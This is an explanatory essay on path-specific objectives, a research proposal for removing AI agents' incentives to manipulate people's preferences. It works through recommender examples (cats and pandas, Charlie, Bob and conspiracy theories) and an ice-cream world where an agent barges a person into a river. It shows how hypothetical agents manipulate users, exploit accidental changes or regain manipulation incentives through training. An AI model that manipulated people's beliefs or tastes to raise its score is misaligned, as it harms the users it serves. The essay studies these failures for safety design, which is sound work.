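# AI agents that plan around people as they would have been without the agent's influence

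## Why an agent would be built to ignore its influence on people

A path-specific objective is a goal for an AI agent that counts only some of the effects of the agent's actions. The agent still tries to score highly, but it chooses its actions as if it could not change some part of the world that its designers have specified, most often something about people, such as their beliefs, tastes or habits. Researchers in AI safety proposed such goals to guard against manipulation, because an agent that counts no gain from changing people has no reason to try to change them. The drawback is that the agent plans around people as they would have been without its influence, even though the people it deals with may already have changed.

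The usual example is a content recommender, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees next. If its designers score it by clicks, it can earn them by learning what each user likes, as the designers intended, or by making users easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stresses the second possibility in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the same passage, quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trace the incentive to training over long horizons. If next month's clicks count, the recommender can gain by shifting users' tastes now so that they are easier to satisfy later. Ward, Everitt and colleagues,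 in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, think a weaker version of the incentive exists even within one exchange, because a user reads a post before deciding whether to like it. They also say it is unclear whether current systems manipulate anyone.

A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example of the incentive to influence users. A recommender lines up five posts, each behind a link, and at each link the user either clicks or leaves the site. A link to a cat post gets a click with probability 0.5. The first link to a panda post gets a click with probability 0.4, but a user who reads one panda post changes their mind about pandas and clicks every later panda link. Five cat posts bring in about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring in 2. The recommender therefore does best by showing the animal the user initially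 likes less, purely because the first panda post changes the user's mind.

Changing the score to discourage this influence is difficult. A recommender that loses points for changing people's tastes would be penalized whenever a user discovers a new interest. Penalizing only bad changes requires somebody to specify which changes are bad, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable". A further difficulty, modeled formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), is that a person's standard for judging outcomes can itself change under the AI's influence, so the same event can be good by the earlier standard and bad by the later one. Each of the eight natural notions of alignment compared in that paper either can fail to avoid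 undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

A designer also could not tell from click records which changes to penalise. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore leave the reward roughly as it is and try to remove the agent's incentive to change people at all.

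### Reading an incentive off a diagram

One has to detect a reason before one can remove it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes and arrows, with no loops. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses. Utility nodes stand for what its score counts, and no arrows leave them. The rest are chance nodes (the paper calls them structure nodes), which stand for whatever else matters in the situation. An arrow into the decision node means the agent can observe that thing before it chooses. Any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

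In the diagram for the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The user's original opinions inform a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to decide. The posts then affect the user, and a separate node, "influenced user opinions", represents the user's opinions after reading them. Clicks depend on those influenced opinions and on the posts.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if changing that variable is a way for it to score better. The formal version compares two expected scores. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

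$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

Here $U$ is the total utility, $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the decision had been some alternative $d$. The right-hand side is the ordinary expected score. The left-hand side is the expected score when only $X$ is set to its value under $d$ and everything else follows the agent's real decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this more intuitively in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They give the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in all other ways, and check whether the first copy makes any difference to the score.

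An incentive can be ruled out from the diagram alone, without calculating these expectations. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Influenced user opinions lie on such a path. A recommender might also score better if users had started with different opinions, but it has no instrumental control incentive on those original opinions because no arrow leads to them from its choice of posts. The definition also deliberately excludes side effects, so a variable that the decision changes but that has no directed path to the score fails the test, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way.

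*MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method that limits how far ahead an agent's goal reaches. The paper shows that an agent trained this way has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately affects, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over later states too.

A missing path in the diagram rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that some numbers would create one, not how strong it would be. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the agent, even when the physical system is the same. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers a system that learns to estimate the reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. This system has an instrumental control incentive over the future state if the analyst draws its utility as the reward, but not if the analyst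 draws it as the estimate.

The test suggests fixing the recommender by breaking the path. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those influenced opinions no longer affect the score. In the panda example, a user whose tastes never changed would click about 0.66 times on five panda posts and 0.97 times on five cat posts, so a recommender that maximises predicted clicks shows the cats.

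### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this repair. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate part, $Z$, which needs the repair. In their recommender example, the user's loyalty to the platform is robust and the user's preferences are delicate, on the view that it is fair to win loyalty with good service but unfair to try to change people's preferences.

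Delicate state is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily lead to harm. A reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the state's possible values, as with political views, or there may be one that the designers cannot be trusted to write down. The reward may be impossible to enforce because the delicate state is the machinery that issues it, and an agent that altered the machinery would escape the penalty. Pursuing the reward may be illegal, as when $Z$ is the market price of an asset. Or the designers may want this agent to leave a matter to others, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

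Leaving the delicate state $Z$ out of the reward does not remove the agent's incentive to change it, because $Z$ can affect things that are in the reward. For example, a reward for clicks does not include opinions, but the recommender still gains by changing them because opinions affect clicks.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but open to deliberate manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security, in which a program makes the user type "Delete my_repo" before it erases anything. This prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an intruder. They hypothesize that political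 beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people manage to think for themselves under pressure from many directions.

### Building the objective

The path-specific objective scores each action by its effects along some causal paths but not others. It is based on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001 in the field of causal inference. Medical researchers use them to measure how much of an effect occurs through one path. Farquhar and colleagues turn this measure into an objective for an agent to maximise.

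The calculation starts with a baseline, a default action $\bar a$ that the designers choose, perhaps using a simple policy they trust. They also treat the agent's later decisions as fixed by the policy it currently expects to follow. This leaves only one decision open at a time, so the test for single decisions applies.

Next, the planning model computes how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the baseline action. If the delicate state is a person's tastes, the result describes the counterfactual person, meaning the person as they would be under the baseline.

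The model then runs forward once for each action the agent could take. The robust part of the world responds to the candidate action as it normally would. But wherever the calculation needs a value for the delicate state, the model puts in the value from the baseline run and disregards whatever the candidate action would have done to it. The agent takes the action with the highest total. In symbols,

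$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) \;=\; \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

The left-hand side is the path-specific objective for a candidate action $a$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is total reward. The other symbols are:

- $\bar a$, the baseline action;
- $\pi$, the policy assumed for the agent's later decisions;
- $G'$, the diagram that remains after the designers delete the arrows leading into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state, from the present step onwards;
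- $\epsilon$, all the chance factors that the model does not explain, in effect one particular run of luck, over which the agent averages;
- $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, the values that the delicate state would take under the baseline action, with the same run of luck.

So the right-hand side is the ordinary total reward from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards, except that the delicate state takes its baseline values throughout. The two sides may differ by a constant, the expected reward under the baseline, but this is the same for every candidate action and so doesn't affect which one scores highest.

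$G'$ must also omit the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state, because otherwise the agent could influence people indirectly. For example, a recommender could build up a user's habit of daily visits and let those visits change the user's tastes. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still accounts for how people's tastes affect what they click on. It ignores only its own effect on those tastes. Carey describes the agent's task as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

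Designers can estimate $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ in several ways, such as simulating a trusted policy or holding the delicate state at its present value, but the estimate must not depend on anything the candidate action affects, or the agent regains its incentive to influence people. Over more than one time step, experiments alone cannot reveal the path-specific effect, because a user who has read a post cannot also show how they would have turned out without reading it. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions. Carey notes that Carroll and colleagues found one natural set of assumptions that makes it possible to infer the missing clicks, essentially by working out a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over many interactions.

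### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small invented world. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a small reward. The short path is quick and would pay well, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. The agent can barge the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state, and these are the payoffs:

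| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. Barging earns nothing in itself and is valuable only because of how it affects the person's position. The path test picks out this pattern, in which one arrow runs from the action to the position and another from the position to the reward.

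With the path-specific objective and a baseline in which the person stays put, the agent calculates every outcome as if the person were standing on the short path, whatever the agent does. Taking the short path scores 0 because the person is in the way. Barging and then taking the short path also scores 0, because the model puts the person back on the path before it works out the second move. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

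This is a poor result under the original reward, 1 point instead of 10. The authors accept it because they assumed from the start that the reward leaves out something the designers care about. To measure what the designers really want, they add an "oracle" score with a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets −1 on that score, and the agent with the path-specific objective gets 1, the best available score.

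A designer who could write down the penalty would not need the path-specific objective. Here the penalty is easy to write, because everyone agrees that people should not end up in the river. But the example shows that the objective can produce the same behaviour without anyone specifying what is bad about the river. That would make it useful for tastes and beliefs, where nobody knows the right penalty.

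### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective makes the agent indifferent to its effect on people, so it does not try to influence them but may still do so unintentionally. Ward and colleagues contrast this with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving people away from a baseline and so make it actively avoid influencing them. That penalty also gives the agent a reason to control people in order to hold them near the baseline, and it may then work to keep a user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this problem, but it does not prevent echo chambers and other feedback loops that arise without anyone aiming at them.

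Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective may still affect the delicate state systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. In their example, the content that most interests a user, given the user's present view of the world, would also radicalise the user. A recommender with a path-specific objective would choose that content only because it interests the user, but the user would still move towards extremism. In their recommender simulation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random.

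Armstrong and Gorman had raised a similar objection to the earlier version of the idea in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). Their example is a mobile game that pits a new player against a stronger opponent with a flashy, expensive sword, so that the player loses, overrates the sword and buys one. In the discussion that followed, one of the paper's authors agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the term to mark the difference. The reply was that the danger goes beyond side effects, because if the delicate variable carries statistical information about the score, an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable on purpose.

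How much this matters in practice depends on stability, which is hard to establish. A single harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but there is no comparable way to show stability. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical matter and a question of degree. Two years later, Carey still called it an open question when the variables in his examples, such as users' opinions, would withstand influence that the agent does not intend.

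## Why removing the incentive makes the predictions false

A recommender with a path-specific objective leaves people's tastes alone because it wrongly forecasts what would happen if it changed them. Its designers intend this error, and correcting it would restore the recommender's incentive to manipulate people. The example of the cat and panda posts is small enough to check every step.

### Cats and pandas, link by link

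Koen Holtman, a researcher who works on agents that plan in altered models of the world, proposed the example in the discussion under *Counterfactual control incentives*. A user reaches a link only by clicking all the earlier ones, so five cat posts, each with a click probability of 0.5, bring in an average of

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97 \text{ clicks.}$$

For five panda posts, the answer depends on who is clicking. A user who keeps their original opinion of pandas clicks each link with probability 0.4, which gives

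$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66 \text{ clicks.}$$

The actual user leaves at the first link 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, they come to like panda posts after seeing the first one and click all five, so the average is 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks.

Holtman stipulates that the agent's predictive model contains both panda figures, 0.4 for the first link and certainty for the later ones, so the recommender has all the information it needs. But its objective makes it calculate every click from the user's original opinion, so it values the panda posts at 0.66 clicks and shows the cats. Holtman calls this a type of myopia, which makes the agent manipulate the user less than it would need to in order to get the most clicks.

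| Plan | Forecast value | Realised value |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The forecast value is the planning model's estimate of what a plan will achieve, and the realised value is what the plan achieves with the actual person. The two agree for the cat posts, because a person's opinion of pandas doesn't affect their clicks on cat posts. The forecast is wrong only for the plan that the agent rejects, so a designer who compared this recommender's forecasts with its click records would find no error.

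The error would show up if the site ran out of cat posts. Holtman points out that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whatever the agent chooses. With only panda posts to show, the recommender would predict 0.66 clicks and get 2.

### What the gap is

The gap is the difference between how the counterfactual person and the actual person would respond in the same situation. Write $p(r \mid x, z)$ for the probability of response $r$ in situation $x$ when the delicate state has the value $z$. If $\bar z$ is the counterfactual person's value and $z$ is the actual person's, the gap is

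$$p(r \mid x, z) - p(r \mid x, \bar z).$$

After one panda post, the gap for a click on a panda link is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the gap for a click on a cat link is zero. A gap appears only when the agent has moved the person away from the baseline and the response depends on what changed. The gap reflects only the agent's own influence. If a friend persuades the user to like pandas, this would have happened under the baseline too, so it changes both versions of the user and creates no gap.

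The gap can also make a forecast too high. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* includes an example of a recommender whose clickbait is popular at first but leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations. An agent that predicts clicks based on users' original trust will keep expecting those clicks after users have lost that trust.

Ordinary model error is a mistake in $p$, and more data reduces it. The gap remains even if $p$ is perfect, because it comes from the value of $z$ that the designers choose for the model. Holtman's paper, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), builds such altered worlds by diagramming the real one and changing part of the diagram. One example is a game in which a red die has a six on every side. An agent that planned in that world and played in the real one would predict a six on every roll, and no number of real rolls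 would correct the prediction.

More data about actual people may not even reveal what the counterfactual person would do. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that learn only from what did happen. However much data or capacity they have, they cannot work out on their own what would have happened under a different action and the same hidden disturbance. The paper deals with physical systems, such as a boat in a current, and for many of these it offers a remedy, which is to add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the observed outcome. This is nearly right when forces act smoothly. In four simulators, it raised the accuracy of the counterfactual predictions ($R^2$) from 38–46% to 86–96%. The remedy probably doesn't carry over to people, because it assumes smooth changes and the panda reader jumps from 0.4 to certainty after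 one post.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a similar difficulty in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In a variant of their mobile game, a new player loses to an opponent with a flashy mace. The player then overrates the mace and also starts learning how to use one. To ignore the first effect, the matchmaking agent has to predict what a player would buy if they had started learning to use a mace but still rated maces no higher than swords. No such player appears in its data, so a model can predict that this player would buy either the cheaper sword or the mace and still fit the data perfectly. If the model predicts the mace, the agent keeps promoting the mace, as it would have under its original objective.

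### Why the designers cannot simply update the model

The model's owner might try to close this gap by refitting the model to recent behaviour, as they would with an outdated model. Here, refitting can restore the incentive that the design removed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks.

Their test for whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way is whether it would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For this recommender, the answer depends on where the click model came from. If developers fitted it to past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to posts would change the fitted model and therefore the recommender's policy. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, even though its causal influence diagram has no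 path from the users' influenced opinions to the score.

In the panda example, suppose the developers fit one click rate for panda links to the records of users who were offered five panda posts in a row. Such a user sees 2.6 links on average and clicks 2 of them, so the fitted rate is 2/2.6, or about 0.77. This is higher than the 0.5 for cats, so the recommender shows pandas. If panda posts had no effect on opinions, the same procedure would give 0.4 and the recommender would show cats. The influence on users therefore determines the policy, even though the model treats every user's tastes as fixed.

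Kenton and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from a diagram alone whether the incentive is gone, and they suspect that Everitt and colleagues had a different kind of click model in mind. Everitt and colleagues do warn that the model must predict the original user's clicks, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Carey and colleagues had earlier suggested showing only one post to each user. In the panda example, either method gives 0.4 for pandas and 0.5 for cats. The design needs these values, but they make the forecast for five pandas false. Holtman objects that one post per user leaves very little training data, so the recommender may perform much worse.

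A gap is a mistake about what the person will do, and it can occur even if the person's wishes never change. For example, someone who has merely got used to an assistant's evening reminders will respond to them differently from someone who has not. A conflict between a person's earlier and later wishes is a different problem, because it concerns which wishes the agent ought to serve.

### Past shift and future shift

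A past shift is a change that the agent's earlier actions have already made in the actual person, while a future shift is a change that the plan it is now considering would make. If a user came to like pandas after the agent showed them a panda post yesterday, that liking is a past shift. It would be a future shift for a user who has never seen a panda post but would come to like pandas if the agent showed them one.

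The agent's present decision can affect only future shifts, so only those can give it a reason to manipulate. To lose the incentive, the agent must ignore future shifts, but it can take account of past ones. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in their ice-cream world with an agent that takes a random action one time in ten. This agent never barges the person into the river on purpose, but it sometimes does so by accident. Its model holds the person's position fixed at wherever they are now, so after an accident the agent sees that the short path is clear and takes it. It earns 1.43 on average under the original reward, compared with 1 for the agent that makes no random moves.

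If the designers had projected the counterfactual person from a moment before the accident, the agent would instead have treated the path as blocked by someone who was no longer there. In the panda example, suppose the user has just read a panda post and four links remain. A recommender that still works from the user's original opinion values four panda links at about 0.65 clicks and four cat links at about 0.94, so it shows cats, even though four panda links would have brought in 4 clicks.

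If the agent will change a person later, and the person's response depends on that change, every version of the design predicts a response that differs from the real one. A change the agent has already caused creates this error only if the designers project the counterfactual person from a point before the change.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that removing the incentive makes predictions false has four premises:

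1. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over the delicate state only if a path runs from its action through that state to its score.
2. When the score depends on what people do, such a path exists, because what people do depends on their beliefs, tastes and habits.
3. The designers cannot stop the agent's actions from affecting people, so they have to cut the path between people and the score.
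4. To cut it there, they must compute people's responses from the baseline values of the delicate state.

The agent predicts how a person would respond if it had never influenced them, but the person's real response depends on how they are now. The prediction is therefore false whenever the agent has changed something about the person that affects their response.

The path requirement is the most secure premise, because Everitt and colleagues proved it for a single decision. Without a path, either the action does not affect the delicate state or the delicate state does not affect the score. In both cases, replacing the state's value with the value it would have had under another action does not change the expected score.

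For most agents that serve or work with people, the path from the agent's actions to its score runs through people's behaviour, but designers can choose a score for which this is false. Holtman says the designers of the mobile game could pick each player's opponent with a random number generator. The matchmaker would then have no incentive to manipulate anyone and would need no false forecasts, but it would also stop pursuing sales. He also considers a gradual approach, in which the designers keep finding ways that the choice of opponent affects purchases and treat each one counterfactually. Each step makes the agent less able to choose actions that raise purchases in the real world.

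Carey and colleagues state the third premise in their original proposal. They write that the incentive depends on two links, posts influencing opinions and opinions influencing clicks, and that "there is not much we can do" about the first link. A site could refuse to carry posts that change people's opinions, but it would have to know which posts those are, and it could carry few posts on politics or culture.

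The fourth premise can be made exact by comparing forecast value with realised value. For a plan $a$ and a baseline $\bar a$, the average error in the forecast is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}],$$

where $U_a$ is the score that the plan really earns and $U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$ is the score it would earn if the delicate state took its baseline values. When $a$ is the best plan for an ordinary agent, the definition of an instrumental control incentive compares these same two quantities. Everitt and colleagues identify the comparison with what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect on the score that runs through one particular variable.

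For the panda plan, the forecast is off by 2 − 0.66 = 1.34 clicks, which is also how much the recommender would gain from the change in the user's opinion. A designer who corrected this forecast would add those 1.34 clicks back to the panda plan's score, making it higher than the cat plan's.

### Using the counterfactual person only to keep score

Giving the counterfactual person a smaller role might avoid the false predictions. The agent would accurately predict what people will do, including how its own actions will change them, but judge the results by the standards those people would have had without its influence. It would then seem to gain nothing by changing people's standards.

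*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies two objectives of this kind. One scores every step by the person's initial standards, and the other by the standards the person would have developed without the AI. In both, the real person's behaviour determines what happens. The paper finds that both can still reward the AI for influencing the person.

The panda example shows why. Suppose the recommender is credited for each link it displays with the probability that the original user would have clicked it, but correctly predicts which links the actual user will reach. Someone offered five cat posts reaches 1.94 links on average, each worth 0.5, for a total of 0.97. Someone offered five panda posts reaches 2.6 links, each worth only 0.4, for a total of 1.04. Panda posts still score higher because, although the recommender gets no credit for the user's new opinion itself,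 that opinion keeps the user on the site, where the recommender gets credit for more links.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a man called Charlie, who always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. At first he aims for two and drinks one. The AI judges outcomes by this initial standard, so it makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which scores a perfect 0 by his initial standard and −5 by his new one. If the AI also used his original target to predict his behaviour, it would wrongly expect him to keep drinking one unit whatever it told him, and so would have no incentive to alarm him.

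An agent can also have a reason to stop a person's tastes from changing. The paper describes a robot that plays the cooking game Overcooked with a human who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. Each onion the human handles makes them like onions more. The human is about to carry an onion to the pot, which would help the team's score. But the robot blocks the way, because a human who came to like onions would deliver fewer soups, and the initial standard rewards delivering soups.

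The paper describes scoring by the initial standard as removing "direct" incentives for influence. That description doesn't fit Charlie's case under the path test, because the AI's warnings change his target, which changes how much he drinks, which changes the score.

Using the counterfactual version only for scoring works when the delicate state affects only the score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier designs against reward tampering, in which an agent alters the machinery that issues its reward, assume this. A program that only calculates a reward has no other effect on the world, so the agent can predict the rest of the world accurately and still gain nothing by altering the program, as long as its score comes from the unaltered version. But people act on their beliefs and tastes, so a delicate state of this kind also affects the world that the agent is trying to predict.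 The path-specific objective therefore uses the baseline values in every calculation that involves the delicate state, including the calculation of what people do.

### A path without an incentive

The argument shows what designers must give up to guarantee that the incentive is gone, but an agent with such a path may not have had an incentive in the first place. The path guarantees only that some model fitting the diagram contains one. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it and everything else is zero, so the agent's choice passes unchanged through the delicate state to the score. In some other models that fit the same diagram, influencing people gains the agent nothing.

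The panda example becomes one of these if the first panda post is less persuasive. Suppose a user who has read it clicks each later panda link with probability 0.6 instead of certainty. Five panda posts then bring in about 0.92 clicks, less than the 0.97 from the cats. The two would be equal at a probability of about 0.63. At 0.6, an ordinary recommender with correct forecasts would show the cats and have no incentive to change anyone's opinion of pandas, even though the path is still in the diagram.

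A recommender with the path-specific objective would still value the pandas at 0.66. Its forecast is false here too, even though there was no incentive to remove. The false forecast does no harm here, because both recommenders choose the cats. But the diagram is the same whether the later panda links get a click with probability 0.6 or with certainty, so a designer who has only the diagram must accept the false forecast in both cases.

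## When the model of the uninfluenced person is fixed

An agent's forecasts may miss the changes it has already caused, depending on the anchor, the moment from which its designers project the counterfactual person. The designers can freeze the person as they were at the start of deployment, or start a simulated copy at that moment and run it alongside the real person under a baseline policy. They can also make a new projection at every decision, starting from the person's current state.

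An extension of the panda example shows how far these constructions can differ. Suppose that after the recommender goes live, a popular film raises the chance that a user clicks a panda link from 0.4 to 0.6. One user has also read a panda post, which the recommender showed by accident, and now clicks every panda link. Another user has seen the film but has not read any panda posts. If the simulated copy also sees the film, the expected clicks are:

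| Model of the person | Next panda link, for the user who has read a panda post | Five panda posts, for the user who has not |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Simulated alongside from the start | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Projected afresh from the present | 1 | 1.38 |
| Actual person | 1 | 3 |

The recommender has already shifted the user who read a panda post, and only projecting afresh removes the error caused by that shift. The five panda posts would shift the other user in the future, and all three constructions miss this.

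A frozen model of the user misses changes that the agent didn't cause, such as the effect of the film. Five cat posts are still worth 0.97 clicks under that model, so the recommender keeps showing cats to someone who now prefers pandas. Carroll and colleagues call a user's initial preferences a "very crude" standard for judging later changes, since people's tastes also change on their own. In their simulation, the trained recommenders pushed users' tastes in the opposite direction from the drift under random recommendations. A simulated copy that runs alongside the user can follow such changes, but only if the designers foresee them or add them to the simulation. A new projection from the user's present tastes includes the film's effect.

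Farquhar and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the baseline starts from the present or from the initial state. In their table of possible baselines, every projection starts from the present, and the simplest option holds the delicate state at its current value, $z_t$. In the accompanying text, however, that option holds the state at its initial value, $Z_0$, and they recommend it when designers can record this value and expect little change. Their recommender experiment also uses initial preferences, while their ice-cream example works only with the current state. The two starting points coincide at the first decision, so the difference is easy to overlook. Farquhar and colleagues probably intended the present, because they criticise an earlier method for not updating its counterfactual to "the starting point of each new decision".

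### After an accident

The ice-cream agent that takes a random action 10% of the time shows the effect of making a new projection of the uninfluenced person. It never barges on purpose, but if a random action puts the person in the river, it then takes the short path.

The published scores fit a random move that picks evenly between the two actions that have any effect. The agent then barges by accident 5% of the time, and its average reward is

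$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1) \approx 1.43.$$

The agent gets about 0.88 (rounded to 0.9 in the paper) on the "oracle" score, which subtracts 11 for barging. An agent that pushed the person into the river equally often but never took the short path would get 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the difference comes entirely from what the agents do afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues regard the flexible behaviour as desirable in many cases, and it is hard to object to here, since pretending that the person is still on the path wouldn't get them out of the river.

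Still, the agent benefits from a change that it caused and that its designers did not want it to use. This matters more when using the change also sustains it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more, but he returns to his old views once the AI stops showing them. The AI scores its actions by the standards Bob would have if the AI did nothing, and it has an accurate model of how he actually changes.

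If the model of Bob is fixed at the start, when he is not a believer, the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. If the AI instead replans from the present at every step, it still shows none to an uninfluenced Bob, but it keeps showing them to a Bob who already believes them. Because he is a believer at each decision, showing him another theory scores well, and doing so keeps him a believer for the next decision.

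Replanning from the present also improves the outcome in the paper's clickbait example. An AI that keeps scoring by users' initial standards serves clickbait forever, whereas one that replans switches to ordinary news once users are disillusioned. Replanning therefore lets an agent use accidental changes, and whether that is harmful depends on how it uses them. The ice-cream agent has no reason to influence anyone again, but Bob's AI renews its influence at every step.

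Making each new projection from the present also leaves the designers without a record of the total change, because each projection starts from a person who has already been changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on influence that would need such a record. It measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy, and sets a maximum shift for a single step, $\delta_{\max}$, and a budget for cumulative influence, $B$. The single-step limit would not be enough alone, since a thousand small shifts in the same direction could each satisfy it. To check the budget, designers have to keep a counterfactual that goes back to the start, even if the agent makes its predictions from the present. These limits restrict how much the agent may influence people, but they do not require it to ignore that influence, as a path-specific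 objective does.

### Training over whole trajectories

Making a new projection at each step removes the incentive only if the agent treats each decision separately. Suppose the designers instead compute a path-specific score at every step, starting from the present, and train the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total. In the ice-cream world, barging scores 0 at the first step because the model keeps the person on the path. At the second step the person is in the river, the model starts from there, and the short path scores 10. The total is 10, compared with 1 for the long path, so the agent learns to barge.

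This problem does not arise if the model of the person is fixed at the start, because the short path then scores 0 at the second step too, and barging gains nothing. It also does not arise if the model is a copy simulated alongside the real person, provided that nothing the agent does can affect the simulation.

The value designers substitute for the delicate state must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. Making a new projection at each decision meets this condition within that decision but not across decisions, because today's action affects the state from which tomorrow's projection starts. Always projecting from the starting state gives worse predictions about people who have already changed, but unlike projecting from the present state, it is compatible with training on long-run totals.

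Training that judges each action on its own, as in *MONA*, would stop an agent from barging now to gain later, but not from manipulating someone within a single step. The designers would therefore still need the path-specific objective for each decision.

Training can also bring the incentive back indirectly, when designers choose among trained agents. The ice-cream agent that makes random moves earns 1.43 under the original reward, and the one that never makes errors earns 1. If $b$ is the chance of an accidental barge, and the agent errs equally often once the person is in the river, its average reward is $1 + 9b - 9b^2$. This rises with $b$ until half of all moves are errors. Designers who kept the agents that earned the most would therefore favour error-prone ones, although none barges on purpose. Selecting on the path-specific score would not favour the error-prone agent, because both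 agents score 1.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, observed this kind of effect in small experiments. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its present reward should defect, and on its own it nearly always learned to defect.

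The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still learned only from its present reward. Cooperation is unwanted here because the agent gives up reward now to change the situation in its own favour later.

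One cause was that selection worked over a longer period than the learning inside each copy. When the researchers replaced population-based training with maximising the sum of recent rewards, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step, so the longer period cannot be the only cause. The researchers attribute this result to a correlation between an agent's habits and its situation. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it tends to be in a favourable situation, which makes its habit look better than it is.

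A control experiment supports this. A simple learner with no outer selection, which estimated the value of each action by averaging its past rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The researchers had to choose its starting conditions specially; otherwise it always learned to defect. This matters for projecting afresh because an agent that learns from experience could likewise attribute the benefits of its earlier changes to its current behaviour.

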